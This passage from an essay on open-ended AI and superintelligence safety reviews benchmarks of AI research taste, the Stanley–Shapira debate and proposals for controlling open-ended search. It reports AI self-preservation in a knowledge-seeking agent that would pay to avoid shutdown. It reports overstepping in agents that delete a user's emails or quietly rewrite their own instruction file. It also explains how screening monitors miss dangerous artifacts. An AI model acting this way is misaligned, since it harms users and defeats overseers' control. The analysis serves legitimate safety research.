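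Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals matched the work that the same research communities published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

This standard has the advantage that the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But it rewards predicting what researchers will do, which may not be what they should do. A model would get no credit for an excellent proposal that was completely unexpected, and it could get credit for predicting a fashion that occupies researchers for a year and leads nowhere. The proposals that nobody else made are arguably the interesting ones for a claim about superintelligence.

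The clearest contrast between choosing a question and answering it comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) used a test called SnyderBench to compare models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. The standard for questions is narrow because it is based on one scholar's best-known interests. It is also very high, since most political scientists would presumably fail to pick better questions too. But the models designed better studies than the same scholar, so the high standard doesn't fully explain why they did worse at choosing questions.

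Cao and Yang cite other analyses in which AI-generated research ideas follow one pattern, combining several existing ideas, much more often than human ideas do. They see this as a sign of the vocabulary gap. It may also be partly the same repetition that appears when models are asked to name a tree or give a metaphor for time.

Most of these studies stop at the proposal, and none of them let an AI choose a question and work on it without a time limit, then assessed the result. The closest thing to a full test would be to fund an agent the way one funds a young scientist and evaluate its work after five years, but the model would be long out of date by then.

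### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues see this as a general difficulty in measuring very capable systems. A fixed benchmark gives quick and precise results, but it saturates, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer distinguish them. An open-ended goal such as scientific progress never saturates, but its feedback is sparse and slow because important discoveries are rare and people may take years to recognize them.

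Suppose one system makes an average of two important discoveries a year and another makes one, and the discoveries arrive at random. After a year, there is a 39% chance that the first system won't be ahead. After ten years, the chance is about 4%. A difference this large would be obvious within an afternoon on a benchmark of a thousand questions.

Developers can keep making harder benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues also mention "benchmark stitching", which uses models that have taken several tests to put all the tests on one scale, so that progress remains visible after the easier ones saturate. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to avoid saturation by designing tasks whose best possible score is far above what experts achieve. These methods extend existing measurements to higher levels of ability, but combining tests of problem-solving won't show how well a model chooses which problems to work on.

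High scores also don't always carry over to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its combined index of benchmark results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

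Human review is the usual substitute for a benchmark, but it is unreliable at the speed and scale that AI research would need. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI system called Zochi has had a paper accepted at a major conference, with some human help in preparing the manuscript. But a developer can easily generate many papers with AI and report only the successes. The shadow evaluations avoided both problems by using experts who had thought about the question for months, which is why there were only two evaluations.

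The evaluation problem also affects training. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use reinforcement learning to train models to do research, much as they now train them on mathematics. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether it would have recognized a good one. One of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts.

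Models could be trained today on expert preferences of the kind that TASTE collects. This would probably help them avoid pointless projects, but it might also teach them to avoid ideas that experts don't yet appreciate. In 2011 Lehman and Stanley made a similar complaint about objectives, and a model of expert taste is still an objective, though a much better informed one than the distance to the end of a maze.

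## If superintelligence is open-ended, what follows for safety?

An AI that chose its own research questions well would be very useful, but people wouldn't know what it would work on next. Kenneth Stanley thinks this unpredictability makes superintelligence dangerous in a way that most people who worry about AI have overlooked. They usually imagine an optimizer, a system that pursues a fixed goal as effectively as it can. The standard example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Stanley expects a superintelligence to have no such goal, and thinks people who prepare for an optimizer will choose the wrong precautions.

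Stanley argued for this in 2024 on the podcast *Doom Debates*, whose host, Liron Shapira, unlike Stanley, expects a superintelligence to be an optimizer. Stanley had stopped working on machine learning in large part because he was concerned about the risks, but he has since returned to it at Lila Sciences.

### Would it still steer towards outcomes?

Stanley regards creativity as the most distinctive feature of human intelligence, so he thinks a superintelligence would have to be open-ended. It would choose projects because they were interesting, without a final goal. Setting itself distant goals would help it little, because nobody can foresee which stepping stones lead to them. Its hypotheses would be better than ours, but it would still have to test them. He thinks the danger comes from open-endedness itself, because a curious system might find terrible things interesting.

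Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, predicts a "Moore's law for goal achievement", by analogy with the repeated doubling of computer chip density over decades. He expects the best AI agents to get rapidly better at achieving their goals regardless of the weather or what other people do. Unlike faster computers, agents that get better at achieving goals can interfere with each other, because they share one world and one agent's success may mean another's failure.

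Stanley and Shapira tested their views by asking whether someone who set out to build an electronic computer in 1844 could have succeeded. Stanley thinks the attempt would have failed because the computer needed vacuum tubes, which came from people who were curious about something else. Shapira thinks a superintelligence could have skipped vacuum tubes and built a modern computer on the first try.

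Both seem partly right. Electrical relays existed in 1844, and Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer from them in 1941, so a direct attempt in 1844 might have produced a slow computer. But a modern chip depends on facts about semiconductors that nobody had measured by then, so a superintelligence would have had to do those experiments first. Thinking can replace experiments in fields where people already know the rules, such as mathematics, but much less in other fields.

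The danger doesn't depend much on who is right in the dispute about 1844. A system with the goal of taking over a data center or preventing its own shutdown might need to plan only a few weeks ahead. Stanley accepts that aiming directly at a goal works when the stepping stones are already in place, and they often would be for goals like these. An open-ended process can also contain optimizers, such as the walkers in POET.

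Stanley's better reply is that interests differ from goals. A system with thousands of interests wouldn't enslave humanity to satisfy one of them, because the effort would take too much away from the others. This is a good reason not to expect a superintelligence that sacrifices everything else to make paperclips. However, nearly all interests require energy, computing power and continued existence. Securing these would help with many of them at once, so the argument doesn't rule out a struggle with people over resources.

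Stanley and Shapira also disagree about what people should check. For a system with a fixed goal, most of the work is getting the goal right before switching the system on, but no check made in advance can be enough if the system's interests change with each discovery. Stanley seems right about this, even if Shapira is right that the system would be very good at achieving what it pursued.

### A goal that consists in learning

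The knowledge-seeking agent, which Laurent Orseau introduced in 2011, shows that a system can be curious and an optimizer at the same time. The original agent was meant for worlds without randomness, but Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended the idea in 2013. Like AIXI, the agent updates the probabilities of its hypotheses after each observation, but instead of reward it seeks the largest expected total of:

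information gain = the sum, over every hypothesis ν, of w′(ν) × log₂(w′(ν) / w(ν))

w(ν) is the probability of hypothesis ν before an observation and w′(ν) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a locked room has one of eight equally likely layouts. Looking inside identifies the layout and gives the agent 3 bits. Watching a coin that it knows to be fair gives it nothing, because no hypothesis becomes more or less likely. The agent therefore isn't attracted to television static.

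A system that seeks information gain has one fixed goal, yet nobody could list its future projects, since each depends on what it learned from the last. Information gain is probably a poor substitute for what people find interesting, as Stanley might object. But the example shows that a system can still act to bring about outcomes without having a final end state to reach.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that their agent, which seeks only to learn, avoids traps it could never escape. Shutdown resembles such a trap, because the agent would learn nothing afterwards. If it expected to learn 100 more bits, a 20% chance of immediate shutdown would reduce that by 20 bits on average, so it would give up almost 20 bits of learning to prevent the shutdown. It also has no reason to care about people except as something to learn about. If it thought a new virus was equally likely to spread through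 the air or not, finding out would be worth one bit, regardless of who became infected.

### Motivations that change as the system grows

Orseau's agent never changes its goal, but some researchers think a superintelligence would. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes an open-ended intelligence as having two basic drives, to remain a distinct individual and to grow into something its earlier versions couldn't have understood. The drives conflict because the system has to change to grow, but if it changes completely, it may no longer be the same individual. Observers may be able to work out afterwards which goals such a system was pursuing, but Goertzel thinks they generally can't predict what its goals will be after its next transformation.

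He takes this idea from David Weinbaum. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), Weinbaum and Veitas object to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. They argue that giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem that is already defined, while general intelligence begins earlier, when the problem takes shape. They think values also form gradually, like prices in a market. The same goods first sell at different prices in different places, then buyers and sellers exchange information and the prices converge on one that nobody set in advance. Once a value has settled, it resists change and becomes part of the system's identity. If AI values form this way, developers may have the most influence early on, though Weinbaum and Veitas were writing about the nature of intelligence rather than safety.

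Goertzel concludes that an open-ended intelligence wouldn't cover the universe in paperclips, since this would destroy the system and end its growth. He concedes that a paperclip maximizer may be possible. He would call it a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence, but that doesn't reduce the danger.

In his conversation with Shapira, Goertzel agreed that future systems would become far better at achieving goals, but said this wouldn't be what mattered about them. He compared their advantage to his ability to beat his five-year-old daughter at tag. The comparison is reassuring only because Goertzel cares about his daughter. He wants developers to give AI a similar concern for people from the start, and says he has a mathematical argument that a superintelligence built in the right way would probably keep that concern while modifying itself. He hasn't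 been able to show the same for systems at about human level, or to show that a malevolent superintelligence would become kind.

It is hard to see how concern for people could stay stable if nobody can predict a system's later goals. Goertzel could answer that the basic drives stay the same while everything else changes. He also suggests a second aim, to help all other systems survive and transcend themselves. But a later version of the system might interpret this second aim as permission to change people into something they can't understand, which many people wouldn't want.

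### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why an open-ended search is hard to control. They distinguish between the designer's goals, the rewards used in the search, and the goals of the agents it produces. The reward in an ordinary search is close to the designer's goal, but in an open-ended search it is more like the rules of an economy, which the designer hopes will lead to something good.

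Ecoffet and colleagues apply this to evolution, imagining that its designer wanted a kind and intelligent species. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it produced people who want food and sex and who invented birth control. Safety researchers usually try to make an agent's desires match its designer's intentions. But Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life, such as justice and deep intellectual work, exists because people went beyond what evolution rewarded. A designer who prevented agents from doing this might prevent the best results. However, agents can also go beyond their original incentives in ways nobody would welcome.

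They also compare two societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, while in the other, a central agency controls what they study and share. The free society might publish a recipe for a biological weapon. The controlled one might never invent anything useful, because limits that make a search predictable also tend to prevent the discoveries it is meant to produce.

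Limits don't always hinder open-ended search. Novelty search did far better in the hard maze when outer walls kept the robots in, but those walls excluded only empty space. A safety limit often has to exclude areas where there is much to discover, such as ways to make a virus more contagious, and people may not know where those areas are until the search reaches them.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. The paper illustrates this with a triangle but doesn't prove it, and it seems too strong. A faster and more accurate way to check results could make a search quicker and safer without making it less inventive. The three do compete when checking is slow, though.

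One of their proposals is to keep the search close to behavior that people already know is safe. Suppose each new result must be within one unit of an approved result. If the approved set never grows, the search can't get more than one unit away from it. If people add every result that looks safe, the search could be a thousand units away after a thousand approvals. The rule limits the speed of the search but not where it ends up, so safety depends on whoever approves the results. Stanley tentatively suggests that people should sign off on a superintelligence's biggest decisions. This has a similar weakness, because a system could reach a big result through many small decisions.

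### Surprising isn't the same as harmful

Sheth and colleagues argue that the novelty condition, which they adopt from Hughes and colleagues, makes open-ended systems inherently unpredictable. They conclude that people can't tell whether future artifacts will be safe. This doesn't quite follow, because the loss that measures how surprising an artifact is needn't measure how harmful it is. Go players couldn't foresee AlphaGo's moves, though everyone knew it would only place stones on a board. The argument is stronger for a system that can act in many different ways.

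They also argue, without relying on surprise, that a single test before release isn't enough. They define the risk of an artifact as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer has seen so far, and call the artifact acceptable if this risk is below some threshold. A system whose current artifacts are all acceptable may later produce one that isn't.

Sheth and colleagues take their examples from OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's emails after the software compressed the agent's memory and lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file guiding its own behavior, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks. The first case shows poor memory more than creativity, since the agent was carrying out an ordinary task. The second is closer to what Sheth and colleagues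 fear, but neither agent was open-ended in their sense.

### Which remedies have people tried?

Hughes and colleagues want people to be able to understand what an open-ended system makes, guide what it makes next, and adapt to the results. They call solutions to such problems minimum specifications for any open-ended system worth building. They suggest helping people understand a system through automated tools that explain its behavior, or by designing the system to teach its users.

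People have already guided some open-ended searches. Hughes and colleagues and Sheth and colleagues cite Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Ecoffet and colleagues mention an experiment in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, and propose testing whether such choices also make the results safer. Pictures can do little harm, so Picbreeder is weak evidence about dangerous inventions. Hughes and colleagues still consider how to direct a system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness an open problem.

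People could not inspect everything a fast system produced, so Sheth and colleagues suggest that automatic monitors that use little compute screen every artifact and pass suspicious ones to more capable monitors or to people. Suppose a system makes 10,000 artifacts a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the rest. People would have to inspect only about 210 a day, but about 180 dangerous artifacts would get through each year. The monitor would probably also do worse on new kinds of artifact, which an open-ended system is supposed to produce. Sheth and colleagues suggest monitors that evolve along with the system, but people would then have to trust two changing systems instead of one.

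Sheth and colleagues propose several safety methods as research directions, not complete solutions. These include a limit on how quickly the system's artifacts may become more complex, and safety tests that get harder as the system improves. Developers already use several of the other proposed methods with ordinary models, including written principles and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Success with ordinary models doesn't show that these methods would keep working on a system that never stopped changing.

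Goertzel described one of his team's precautions to Shapira. Their agent, OmegaClaw, can rewrite its own code and has sometimes disabled itself by doing so, so it now tests each change on a copy of itself first. This should catch changes that break the program immediately, but it could miss a change that slowly alters the agent's aims.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to measure how controllable a search is while little is at stake. One would run a search for a while, split it into several copies that undergo different random events, and measure how far the copies diverge. If they ended up in similar places, people could roughly predict what such a search would produce. Another would test whether a search can find good solutions in permitted categories without ever finding any in a forbidden one. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations. The record of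 interventions in nature is mixed: breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

Society would also have to adapt to whatever got through these checks. Hughes and colleagues want governments to be ready to change rules quickly, including after an invention is already in use, and to prevent feedback loops like those behind sudden stock market crashes. They recognize that a harmful invention is easiest to stop before people depend on it, which is also when people know least about what it will do.
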